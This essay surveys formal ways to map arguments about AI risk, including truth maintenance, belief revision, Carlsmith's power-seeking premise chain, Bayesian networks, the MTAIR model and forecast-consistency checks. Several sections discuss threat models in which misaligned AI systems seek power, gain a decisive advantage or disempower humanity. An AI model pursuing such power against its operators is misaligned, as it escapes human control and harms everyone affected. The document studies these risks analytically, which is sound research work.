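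This is one person's exercise, and it leaves out much of the debate. Chalmers later published a reply to 26 responses. But the exercise is still useful because it shows the dispute narrowing from four objections to a single question, whether the proportionality thesis survives the complexity brake. The commentary points out that breaking the deadlock means going further into the arguments on both sides.

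### Tracing support with truth maintenance

Truth maintenance systems, a family of programs older than Dung's method, start from support, whereas his method starts from attacks. Jon Doyle described one in 1979, and de Kleer explains how it worked in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) before proposing a different design. A separate program, the problem solver, draws the conclusions. The truth maintenance system stores the reasons for each conclusion and tracks which conclusions currently hold, without using their content.

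In Doyle's system every belief is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). Each justification has two lists. It is valid when everything on its inlist is in and everything on its outlist is out, and a belief is in when it has at least one valid justification. The outlist makes it possible to write rules of the form "believe this unless that turns up". The running example, without M, would look like this:

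| Claim | Justification | While R stands | After R is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Entered directly | In | Out |
| O | Believe unless R is in | Out | In |
| C1, C2 | Entered directly | In | In |
| C3 | Believe unless O is in | In | Out |
| K | C1, C2 and C3 are all in | In | Out |

Withdrawing R affects O, then C3, then K, but not C1 or C2. If the registry also contained M, K would have a second valid justification and would remain in. Engineers trace the effects of a design change through a safety argument in much the same way.

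This only works if every support link means that the conclusion really rests on the premise, which Horn's loose "supported by" did not guarantee.

Doyle's system also rules out circular support. Suppose a registry gives "many experts are worried" as the reason to believe "the risk is serious", and gives the seriousness of the risk as the reason to believe that experts are worried. The system accepts neither claim unless at least one has support that does not depend on the other.

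When two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces their justifications back to the assumptions behind them. De Kleer shows the benefit with a small puzzle in which x, y and z can each be 0 or 1. If a contradiction depends only on x and y, changing z cannot remove it, so the system records that pair of values for x and y and the program never tries it again.

Doyle's system then has to choose an assumption to drop, and its method is awkward for a registry. It treats a belief as an assumption only if the belief holds because some other statement is out, and it removes the contradiction by finding a reason to bring such a statement in. Suppose long experience convinces everybody that K is false. C1 and C2 were entered directly, so C3 is the only candidate, and the system would drop it by bringing O in. The registry would then record that testing works, when the real explanation might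 be that AI systems never had unintended goals.

Doyle's system can also hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. Given the deadlock over the proportionality thesis, it would mark one side as in and the other as out.

De Kleer's design avoids this by labelling each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. With M on the map and C1, C2, C3 and M treated as assumptions, the label of K is {C1, C2, C3}, {C1, C2, M}. K follows if every assumption in at least one of these sets holds. The label therefore shows that K survives the loss of either C3 or M, but not the loss of C1 or C2.

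The system computes labels from the bottom up. In *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*, Provan (1988) gives an example in which one premise has the label {A, B}, {B, C} and another has the label {A}, {D, E}. To label a conclusion that needs both premises, the system combines each set from one label with each set from the other. It discards {A, B, C} and {A, B, D, E}, because {A, B} is already enough, and keeps {A, B} and {B, C, D, E}.

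De Kleer uses "nogood" for a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction. The system deletes each nogood, and any larger set that contains it, from every label. In another of Provan's examples, a conclusion follows from A3 and A4, and also from A1, A2 and A5. When A1 and A2 turn out to be incompatible, the system deletes the second set, but the conclusion still follows from A3 and A4.

This helps with rival stories, which Wigmore's charts handled poorly. Someone who expects AI to arrive as a collection of narrow services can enter that as an assumption, S, and record {C1, S} as a nogood. The registry then drops only conclusions that need both assumptions. It can develop the consequences of C1 and those of S side by side, whereas Doyle's system would have stopped work on one of the stories.

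De Kleer also recommends giving each justification that might need to be retracted its own extra assumption. The user can then withdraw the link by contradicting that assumption, without deleting the justification. Deleting it can mean recomputing every label in the database, particularly if the justification had helped to establish a contradiction.

### Deciding what to give up

Suppose again that everybody now rejects K. Let W be the warrant, the rule that K follows if C1, C2 and C3 are all true. C1, C2, C3 and W together imply K, so anyone who rejects K must also reject at least one of those four.

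Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, worked out a general account of such retreats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, and their joint model with Gärdenfors still forms the core of the subject. The method begins by finding the largest parts of a theory that no longer imply the unwanted claim. Applied to the list C1, C2, C3 and W, it finds four:

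- C2, C3 and W
- C1, C3 and W
- C1, C2 and W
- C1, C2 and C3

The next step is to select one or more of these sets and keep only the claims they have in common. A person who selects the second set gives up only C2. If she can't decide between dropping C2 and dropping C3, she selects the second and third sets and keeps C1 and W. If she selects all four, she keeps nothing, because no claim appears in every set.

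Logic rules out keeping all four claims, but it gives no reason to drop C2 rather than W. People have to choose on other grounds, such as a ranking of the claims by how confident they are in each, which is one argument for attaching probabilities. Two people with the same map and the same news about K may therefore revise the map differently without either making a logical mistake.

A registry could still list the four candidates, show what else depends on each, and record which one the editors gave up and why. Automating the choice would hide a substantive judgment about AI inside the software.

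### How much there is to compute

The grounded extension is quick to compute, even on a large map, because each round of the procedure either adds an argument or ends the calculation. Listing the preferred extensions can take much longer. A map with 20 separate deadlocks, each between two claims, has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) preferred extensions, because each deadlock can go either way. No known method can quickly check, on every large map, whether a given claim belongs to at least one of them.

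Labels can grow just as quickly, since n assumptions have 2ⁿ possible combinations. De Kleer still thought his system was practical with 1,000 assumptions, because it stores only the smallest sets and a single small nogood can rule out vast numbers of combinations. He argued that only a contrived problem would make the system consider every combination.

Provan was less optimistic. He found that checking whether any supporting sets exist is easy, but that for almost all problems, in the mathematical sense, the computation needed to list every smallest set grows exponentially with the number of assumptions. He concluded that even moderately large problems would be infeasible unless somebody restructured them first. *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving* offers a compromise, an algorithm that uses a cost function to choose which sets to explore. The number of sets it explores grows only polynomially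 with the number of assumptions, even when the full labels grow exponentially.

For arguments about AI risk, a label would probably become too long for people to read before it became too large for a computer to handle. If a conclusion needs ten premises and each premise has two independent reasons behind it, the label contains 2¹⁰ sets, or 1,024. A computer can easily store that many, but nobody will read them all. A short list of the assumptions that appear in every set would be more useful, since the conclusion loses its support if any one of them is withdrawn.

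### Unsupported is not the same as false

De Kleer warns against confusing not believing a statement with believing that it is false. After R is withdrawn, K is out, which means that the registry no longer contains a complete argument for it. K could still be true for a reason nobody has entered. For example, K would be true if M were true but missing from the map.

The difference matters most when other claims rest on K being false. Suppose the registry contains the claim that companies can safely stop monitoring their AI agents, justified by "K is false". If the software treated every unsupported claim as false, withdrawing R would count as evidence for switching the monitoring off, even though somebody had only stopped asserting that test results don't carry over to real use. Alchourrón and colleagues treat removing a claim and adding a new one, such as K's negation, as different operations.

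The same caution applies to O. It is reinstated when R is withdrawn, but only because nobody is objecting to it. The person who withdrew R may think test results do carry over, or may be unsure. If she is unsure, it would be wrong to let O defeat C3 as though someone had established that testing works.

C3 and K are also out for different reasons. C3 faces an unanswered objection, O, and K has lost a premise. To restore C3, someone has to answer O. That could also restore K, as could a new argument for K that doesn't use C3. If a registry marked both claims "rejected", its users couldn't tell which kind of work was needed.

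## Putting probabilities on maps of AI risk

A map that marks each claim as accepted, rejected or undecided can't show that someone thinks a claim is 80% likely. If the conclusion K turns out to be false, the map also gives no reason to drop one premise instead of another. Credences, the probabilities that people give to claims, help with both problems. People can also use them to calculate how much a conclusion depends on each premise and which disagreement between two people matters most.

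### A chain of three claims

Suppose Ana gives a probability of 0.8 to C1, the claim that developers will build AI systems able to act alone for weeks by 2035. On the supposition that C1 is true, she gives 0.5 to C2 (some of these systems will have unintended goals). On the supposition that both are true, she gives 0.4 to C3 (developers will deploy such systems without noticing). Her values for C2 and C3 are conditional probabilities, and multiplying along the chain gives the probability that all three claims are true:

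P(C1) × P(C2 given C1) × P(C3 given C1 and C2) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

This is also her probability for K, the claim that such a system acts at scale against its operators' wishes, but only if K is certain to follow from the three premises and can't come about in any other way.

If two of the values stay fixed, the result rises in proportion to the third. The rate at which it changes is therefore the product of the other two:

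| Claim | Ana's value | Change in result per unit change | Result if the value rises by 0.1 | Result if the claim is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.20 |
| C2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.192 | 0.32 |
| C3 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.40 |

The claim with the lowest probability always has the highest rate, because the rate is the result divided by the claim's probability. News that moves C3 by 0.1 changes Ana's result twice as much as news that moves C1 by 0.1. Even proof of C1 would only raise her result from 0.16 to 0.20, though disproof of any of the three claims would reduce it to zero.

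Tom gives the same claims 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so his result is 0.018. The gap between them is 0.142. To find their crux, one of them can borrow the other's values one at a time:

| Claim | Ana adopts Tom's value | Share of gap closed | Tom adopts Ana's value | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.120 | 28% | 0.024 | 4% |
| C2 | 0.032 | 90% | 0.090 | 51% |
| C3 | 0.120 | 28% | 0.024 | 4% |

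C2 is the crux. Ana's result is more sensitive to C3, but she and Tom hardly disagree about it. Sensitivity shows where one person's view would move most easily, but a crux also requires a sizeable disagreement between people.

The table also shows that C2's share of the disagreement is 90% if Ana adopts Tom's value for C2 but 51% if Tom adopts Ana's, so it would be misleading to say that C2 "accounts for 90% of the disagreement". The shares in a column also don't add up to 100%, because the values multiply. Ratios avoid both problems because they are the same whoever adopts the other's value, and they multiply to give the total. Ana's result is about 8.9 times Tom's, which is 1.33 (from C1) times 5 (from C2) times 1.33 (from C3).

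Agreeing on a claim can even push two people's results further apart. If Tom had given C1 a probability of 0.9, his result would be 0.027. Ana's result would then rise from 0.16 to 0.18 if she accepted his probability for C1, because he is more pessimistic than she is about that claim.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

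Each value is conditional on all the premises above it:

| Premise | Carlsmith's value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
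| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For most of the premises, Carlsmith explains what he thinks could make them false. He gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work instead. This rival scenario of narrow AI services had no natural place on a tree of boxes, but a chain of premises can include it as doubt about a single premise. He thinks premise 4 could be false because he expects smaller failures to give people warning and developers to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

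He didn't want readers to rely on the 5%. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also thought the premises were too imprecise for a prediction market.

In May 2022, he added a note raising his total to more than 10%. He wrote that the probabilities in that part of the report "have shifted", but the report still lists the old values, which multiply to 5%. Only premise 3 or premise 5 could have taken the total past 10% on its own, by rising from 40% to about 78%. Raising each of the first five premises by about a seventh would also have been enough, as would a larger allowance for catastrophes outside the chain.

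Someone who tests AI systems would want to know whether Carlsmith had become more pessimistic about premise 3 or had only started to expect APS systems sooner. A registry could prevent this ambiguity by letting users edit only the premises and calculating the total from them.

Two years after the original report, the forecasting company Good Judgment gathered estimates for the same premises from superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. Their median estimates, in order, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but when asked directly about all six premises together, the group gave 1%. Neither figure need be a mistake, because the median forecaster may differ from one premise to the next, so the medians don't have to multiply to the group's median overall estimate. A map that collects one number per claim from many people and multiplies the medians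 may therefore produce a total that few of them would accept.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. Adopting their value for premise 3 alone would have raised his total from 5.1% to 7.4%, further from theirs. Adopting only their value for premise 5 would have cut it to 0.6%. So their most important disagreement was over premise 5, whether AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. They also differed widely on premise 6, but Carlsmith regards that premise as substantially a matter of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Reading their reviews changed his view only somewhat.

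### Whether long chains understate the risk

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the name "multiple stage fallacy" for the mistake of breaking an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying until the event looks very unlikely. Several errors can produce this result.

One is leaving out other routes to the same conclusion. K could also follow from C1, C2 and M, the claim that some developers will knowingly deploy systems with unintended goals. Ana gives C1 and C2 together a probability of 0.4, and she thinks C3 is false in 60% of those cases. If she gives M a probability of 0.25 when C1 and C2 are true and C3 is false, this route adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.06 and raises her total from 0.16 to 0.22. Small routes also add up, since ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one happens.

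People also forget to condition on the earlier steps. Suppose Ana thinks it equally likely that AI systems will turn out to be hard or easy to inspect. If they are hard to inspect, she puts the chance of unintended goals at 90% and the chance that developers would miss such goals at 70%. If they are easy to inspect, both chances are 10%. Her averages are 50% and 40%, which match the values in her chain. But if a system does have unintended goals, it is probably hard to inspect, and the chance that developers miss them rises to 64%. The correct product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.256, well above the 0.16 she gets by multiplying the averages by 0.8.

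The chain rule holds even when the steps depend on each other. Ana's mistake was to use an average where the formula requires a conditional probability. The same mistake can also overstate the risk. If early signs of unintended goals made developers more watchful, C3 would be less likely given C2 than it is on average.

Finally, people may hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 1. If someone never goes above 90%, multiplying the probabilities of ten premises gives at most 35%, even if all ten are practically certain.

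Carlsmith discusses all three errors. He accepts that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. His figure is therefore a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he would be much less worried if he learned that even one premise was false, which suggests that he thinks most of the risk comes from cases where all the premises are true. He also points out that some events require many things to happen, and that a person who estimates the conclusion directly can overlook this.

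As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These again multiply to about 5%. He doesn't claim this is strong evidence against bias, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

He also restated the argument in positive terms, so that the steps describe how things go well. This is a weaker check than it seems, because each positive step only negates a negative one. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, has suggested that it may be more natural to see many separate ways for things to go wrong. On that view, safety is the outcome that depends on a chain of steps. Someone has to find a method for aligning AI, every leading developer has to adopt it, and it has to keep working as systems improve. If each step has a probability of 70% given the ones before, the chance of success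 is only 34%. Chains tend to make their final outcome look unlikely, so building one that ends in catastrophe and another that ends in safety can show how much the framing alone changes the estimate.

Researchers who model cyber risk from AI have also debated whether to ask experts about the overall harm or about each step of a model. One critic guessed that security experts would give better estimates if asked about the overall harm directly. Jakub Krys, who works on such a model, replied that his team's experience with expert workshops favoured asking about each step, but he treated whether the answers could be combined reliably as a separate question.

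### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a dependency graph with probabilities attached. Each claim is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on whether the first is true. The arrows cannot form a loop. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it, and each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false among its parents.

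Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the size of these tables. A yes-or-no claim with n such parents needs 2ⁿ conditional probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states. Each combination needs only the probability of "yes", because the probability of "no" is 1 minus that number. K has three parents, so it needs eight probabilities. Adding M as a fourth parent would raise that to 16, and a claim with ten parents would need 1,024, far more than anyone could sensibly ask an expert to estimate.

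If K can happen only when C1, C2 and C3 are all true, seven of K's eight conditional probabilities are zero and the network is a chain. If any of those seven is above zero, it represents another route to K. A network can therefore include the routes that chains are criticised for omitting, but only if somebody thinks of them and estimates their probabilities.

Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities a modeller has to supply. Six yes-or-no claims have 64 possible combinations of true and false, so describing them with no assumptions takes 63 numbers (the last follows from the rest). If R (test results do not carry over to real use) affects only O (pre-release testing will catch these systems), O affects only C3, and each premise in the chain affects the later premises and K, 22 numbers are enough. But each missing arrow is also a claim about the world. Leaving out an arrow from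 R to C2, for example, implies that learning R would not change Ana's probability that AI systems have unintended goals.

Modellers can reduce the number of estimates further by using fixed rules. If K is true exactly when all its parents are true, or exactly when at least one of them is, its table contains only zeros and ones, so nobody has to estimate the entries.

A network also passes information backwards, which helps with the problem of what to give up. Suppose Ana gives W, the warrant linking the three premises to K, a probability of 0.75, whether or not the premises are true. Her probability for K is then 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12. If K turns out to be false, her probabilities change as follows, where C2 counts as true only if C1 is, and C3 only if both are:

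| Claim | Before | After K turns out false |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| C2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| C3 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| W | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Using logic alone, Ana could conclude only that at least one of the four claims was false. With probabilities, she doesn't have to choose which one to reject, because all four become less likely, with C3 falling the most. Tom would get different answers from the same news because he started with different credences, and the table would at least show why.

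### Cottier and Shah's diagram

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a 2019 map by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, has arrows but no probabilities. It lists 15 hypotheses as questions, most with related reading or comments. The questions include whether the first AI system with general human-level ability will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, whether current machine learning methods can scale up to that level, and whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to foresee.

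Cottier and Shah included only ideas that they found plausible and that were closely connected to AI systems working against humans. They left out some important premises, such as the complexity of human values, because people in AI safety didn't dispute them. This makes sense in a map of disagreements, but it means nobody can calculate a probability of catastrophe from the map alone, since a premise everybody in the field accepts can still be false.

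Some of their distinctions would still apply in any later model. They ask separately whether AI capabilities will jump on the way to human-level AI and whether they will jump afterwards, because the two jumps would probably have different causes. An algorithmic insight or a sudden increase in resources might cause the earlier jump, while AI systems improving themselves might cause the later one. They note that published work had not clearly distinguished the two.

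The arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow them blindly. A commenter asked why one arrow ran from goal-directed AI to humans being outcompeted economically, and suggested pointing it to a different box. The author who replied hadn't written down the reason in detail and, a few months later, couldn't be certain what it was, though he reconstructed a plausible one. He didn't add the suggested arrow because he thought the connection too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". Recording the reason would matter even more for an arrow with a number attached, because without it nobody could tell whether new evidence should change the number.

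Another commenter pointed out that the map covers accidents with a technical cause. It leaves out misuse and the effect of AI on other dangers, such as nuclear war. It also has no box for whether AI researchers will be careful by default, which bears on the accidents the map does cover.

### MTAIR and the missing numbers

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project aimed to expand Cottier and Shah's map and turn it into a model that could calculate probabilities. David Manheim introduced a series of eight posts on a preliminary version in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) and asked readers for criticism. Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander led the project, and Cottier joined the team.

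Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, while team members from outside the laboratory volunteered. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, later supported all the outside members except Eth, whose funding came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Englander continued with help from another Johns Hopkins institute.

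The model is a set of modules, each with its own smaller network. The input modules cover topics such as hardware progress, neuroscience, and analogies with human evolution. They feed into modules on how people might reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and how fast capabilities would then grow. The team treats HLMI as a precursor to AI that transforms the world. Another module covers mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues goals of its own. Others represent the success or failure of different lines of safety research. The outputs are types of disaster.

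The output "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" shows what this adds to a chain. It requires that the leading AI project, or a coalition of projects, gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and be misaligned. Misalignment can come from the technology or from the people in charge, so the model contains two routes where a simple chain might have had one. The speed of progress affects both requirements, because faster growth leaves less time to correct a misbehaving system and widens the leader's advantage over its rivals. Someone who estimated the two requirements separately and multiplied them could easily miss this connection. Ana made the same mistake about systems that are hard to inspect.

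"Loss of Control", the other main output, covers disasters in which no one gains a decisive advantage. In one version, AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, and humanity's influence gradually fades. In another, competition destroys most of what people value even though every AI system does what its operators want. Carlsmith's chain requires misaligned AI, so it doesn't cover the second version.

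At least one part of the model came close to a real calculation. The team assumes that the leading project has in effect taken over if it would come to produce more than half of world output just by growing faster than everyone else. The model can use the project's size when it reaches HLMI and its growth afterwards to estimate how long this would take, then compare that time with the project's likely lead over competitors. The team treats this as a generous upper limit on the advantage a project would need, because people have taken over countries through political manipulation without first owning half of the economy.

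The team acknowledged that its model of disasters was more binary than the team thought justified. It also acknowledged that the model ignored the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control, and the possibility that some AI systems would be aligned and others would not.

MTAIR used Analytica, commercial software for building quantitative models. The free version ran on Windows and could edit only small models, and the team described the licence needed to edit the full model as expensive. The team hoped to release the model files, at least on request, and a commenter was told that the model was available privately. So most readers of the posts could see pictures of the model but couldn't change a number and see how the result changed.

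Getting the numbers was the larger problem. The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and records how often each outcome occurs. The team first wanted to know whether experts meant the same things by the same words, because an estimate of when HLMI will arrive is no use if people define HLMI differently or reject the concept. It therefore tried pile sorting, a method from anthropology in which a person sorts cards bearing terms from the field into groups and explains the choices aloud.

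When the team published its elicitation plans, it had tested these methods internally but not yet used them with outside experts. It hadn't worked out how to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion. It also hadn't decided who counts as an expert, or whether experts' probabilities were worth having, since generalist forecasters might be better at producing them. The team thought the conceptual map might prove more valuable than any numbers.

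The team's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, came out in June 2022. Its abstract says "the initial software-based implementation" can incorporate probability estimates, but doesn't give any. The project seems to have produced a much better map and a way to run the calculation, but not the expert estimates the calculation needed. A later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, took up the idea using language models.

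### A tree meant for every worldview

In 2026, a team led by Sean Herrington at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried a much smaller model that anyone could fill in on a website. The team started from the wide disagreement between computer scientists such as Yann LeCun, whose probability of human extinction from AI it puts below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, whose probability it puts above 99.99%. It wanted a structure that even these two could accept, a requirement it called "worldview independence", and concluded that every part would have to be a mathematical statement.

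The tree does this by dividing the future into cases that can't overlap and leave nothing out. If A is the claim that AI makes the danger worse, then for any catastrophe E:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A)

The standard tree first separates futures in which AI makes the danger worse from those in which it doesn't. It then divides the futures in which it does by whether most of the danger comes from a single AI or from several. For a single AI, the tree splits on whether the AI has an internal model of the danger it causes, and finally on whether it expects the danger to happen. A missile detection system that a nuclear power trusts to order retaliation could cause a catastrophe without having an internal model of that danger.

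The split between AI and non-AI futures is less straightforward than the formula. The team admits that "AI makes the danger worse" is hard to define precisely and that its members have argued about the definition. Two users can therefore accept the same mathematics while assigning probabilities to different claims.

Building the tree helped its makers realise that they had been assuming dangerous AIs would cause a disaster on purpose. They came to think it much more likely than before that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI could cause one by mistake.

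For each value in the tree, the website calculates how fast the final probability changes with it. These rates behave differently from those in a chain. Suppose a user gives A a probability of 0.7, and catastrophe a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.02 if A is false. The total probability of catastrophe is then 0.146. It changes by 0.7 per unit change in the 0.2, because A has a probability of 0.7. It changes by only 0.18 per unit change in the probability of A, because that is the difference between 0.2 and 0.02. If catastrophe were equally likely whether or not A was true, changing the probability of A would not change the total.

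The crux analysis works like the comparison between Ana and Tom. In the team's example, user A puts the probability of catastrophe in a world with several powerful AIs at 10%, and user B puts it at 15%. Adopting the other user's value would move A's total 2.2 percentage points towards B's, or B's total 2.4 points towards A's. The movements differ because A gives that world a weight of about 44% and B gives it about 48%. The website also shows when agreeing on a value would move two totals further apart.

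Users can enter ranges instead of single values. The website either treats the errors in them as independent or takes the worst case, in which they all go in the same direction. If Ana gave ranges of 0.7 to 0.9, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.6 for her three claims, the worst-case range for the result would be 0.04 to 0.38. Independent errors would partly cancel out and give a narrower range. The team recommends the independent setting, but people who are too pessimistic about one question on AI are often too pessimistic about the next. Carlsmith found that sampling from ranges narrowed his own spread a little, and warned that the sampling missed some of the correlations.

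The website also offers ready-made worldviews for prominent people, which an AI system estimated from their public statements. The team says clearly that these people haven't endorsed the numbers. But the crux analysis treats an estimated value the same as one that a person entered, so a user who compares herself with a well-known sceptic could find a crux that exists only in the AI system's guess. The website should at least show where such values came from wherever it displays them.

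Commenters mostly complained about the choice of questions. Two of them thought it irrelevant whether the AI has a model of the catastrophe, and one suspected that the team had added that node to accommodate LeCun's views. A team member replied that they had added it after realising that "AI" also covers old-fashioned systems like the chess computer Deep Blue. The same two commenters named questions they thought more important, one about how fast AI will improve and whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and the other about whether a strong ban treaty will be put in place. The team member conceded that a shared structure will contain parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others.

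The formula holds for any division into cases, so the missing questions could be added. But asking five more yes-or-no questions in every branch would multiply the number of branches by 32, and the user would have to think about all of them.

A tree built around the wrong questions can also hide a crux. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy through the premises behind each man's position, and finds that they agree on values and mostly agree on current facts. One root disagreement is about learning from mistakes. LeCun holds that countermeasures always emerge for new technologies, so people can manage the risks as they go. Yampolskiy answers that an existential risk allows no second chance. If the tree had no node for this dispute, LeCun would give a low probability of catastrophe in every branch and Yampolskiy a high one, and the crux analysis would list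 this one disagreement as several. Some forecasting researchers avoid this by first asking people which questions would change their minds and then building the tree.

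## Keeping linked forecasts consistent and finding what divides people

People who give probabilities to related claims usually consider them one at a time, and the results often break the rules of probability. A set of probabilities that obeys those rules is called coherent. A registry can easily check coherence with software, because the check requires no knowledge of AI. Finding out why two people with coherent forecasts disagree is much harder.

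### Probabilities that don't fit together

Suppose a forecaster called Maya is thinking about two events. A is that an AI system causes over $1 billion of damage by the end of 2028. B is that the US government requires safety tests before release by the end of 2030. She gives A a probability of 0.3. She gives B a probability of 0.5 if A happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. Her overall probability for B should therefore be:

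P(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

When somebody asks her about B on its own, she says 0.35. If she is willing to bet at her own odds, she will accept all four of these deals:

- She buys, for 35 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if B happens.
- She sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if B happens. Both sides cancel the deal if A doesn't happen.
- She sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if B happens. Both sides cancel the deal if A does happen.
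- She sells, for 12 cents, a ticket that pays 40 cents if A happens.

Together they lose her money whatever happens (amounts in cents):

| Outcome | Ticket on B | B if A | B if not A | Ticket on A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +65 | −50 | 0 | −28 | −13 |
| A only | −35 | +50 | 0 | −28 | −13 |
| B only | +65 | 0 | −90 | +12 | −13 |
| Neither | −35 | 0 | +10 | +12 | −13 |

The loss is the difference between 0.35 and 0.22. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

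Maya can make her forecasts consistent by lowering B to 0.22. She could also keep B at 0.35 and either raise A to 0.625 or raise her probability for B given A to about 0.93. The arithmetic shows that at least one of her numbers has to change, but not which one. Similarly, logic showed that people had to give up one of the claims behind K, but not which one.

Coherent forecasts can also all be badly wrong. Leo gives A a probability of 0.9, and gives B 0.9 if A happens and 0.4 if it doesn't. He puts B at 0.85, which is exactly what his other numbers imply, so nobody could make a Dutch book against him. If neither event happens, Maya's Brier score is about 0.11 and Leo's is about 0.77. The score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Two events are too few to judge anyone's skill.

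### Markets that update linked questions

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade tickets like Maya's and treat the price as a probability. Each question has its own price, so if bad news raises the price of A, the price of B doesn't change until a trader notices the connection.

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market that makes the connection itself. An automated market maker stores a probability for every combination of outcomes and always offers to trade. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to q gains w × ln(q/p) if the event happens and w × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where w sets the size of the stakes. A negative result is a loss. Traders can bet on A, on B, or on B given A. If the market begins with Maya's coherent numbers, a single trade has these effects:

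| Trade | A | B given A | B given not A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Raise A to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Raise B to 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Raise B given A to 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

With w at $100, the trader in the last row gains $47 if both events happen, loses $92 if A happens without B, and breaks even if A doesn't happen.

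In the third row, raising B also raises A, because a new testing law would be some evidence that an AI disaster had happened. This is a problem if the trader raised B for a reason that doesn't make a disaster more likely, such as a party promising the law in its manifesto. To avoid moving A, the trader would have to bet separately on B given A and on B given not A, or somebody would have to add a question about the election.

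Storing every combination of answers soon becomes impossible, since 30 yes-or-no questions have over a billion. DAGGRE and its successor SciCast, two George Mason University projects that ran public markets of this kind in the 2010s, used Bayesian networks to keep the calculation manageable.

Maya's mistake can't appear in such a market, because every price comes from the same set of probabilities. But the links are only as good as the traders' knowledge, and traders have to be willing to bet on them. Markets also suit many questions about AI risk poorly, because few people want to tie up money until 2100 and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will be extinct.

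### Testing language models for consistency

Consistency is an appealing test for long-range forecasts because nobody has to wait for the outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied it to language models. They started with questions from forecasting sites and news articles, and had GPT-4o write logically related questions. They then asked each model about every question separately. Their ten checks include:

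- **Negation:** the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question get the same answer.
- **Consequence:** if P implies Q, then Q is at least as likely as P.
- **And:** "P and Q" is no more likely than either P or Q, and no less likely than their probabilities allow.
- **Conditional:** the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of "P and Q".
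- **Expected evidence:** the check that Maya failed.

The others cover "or" and a chain of three events.

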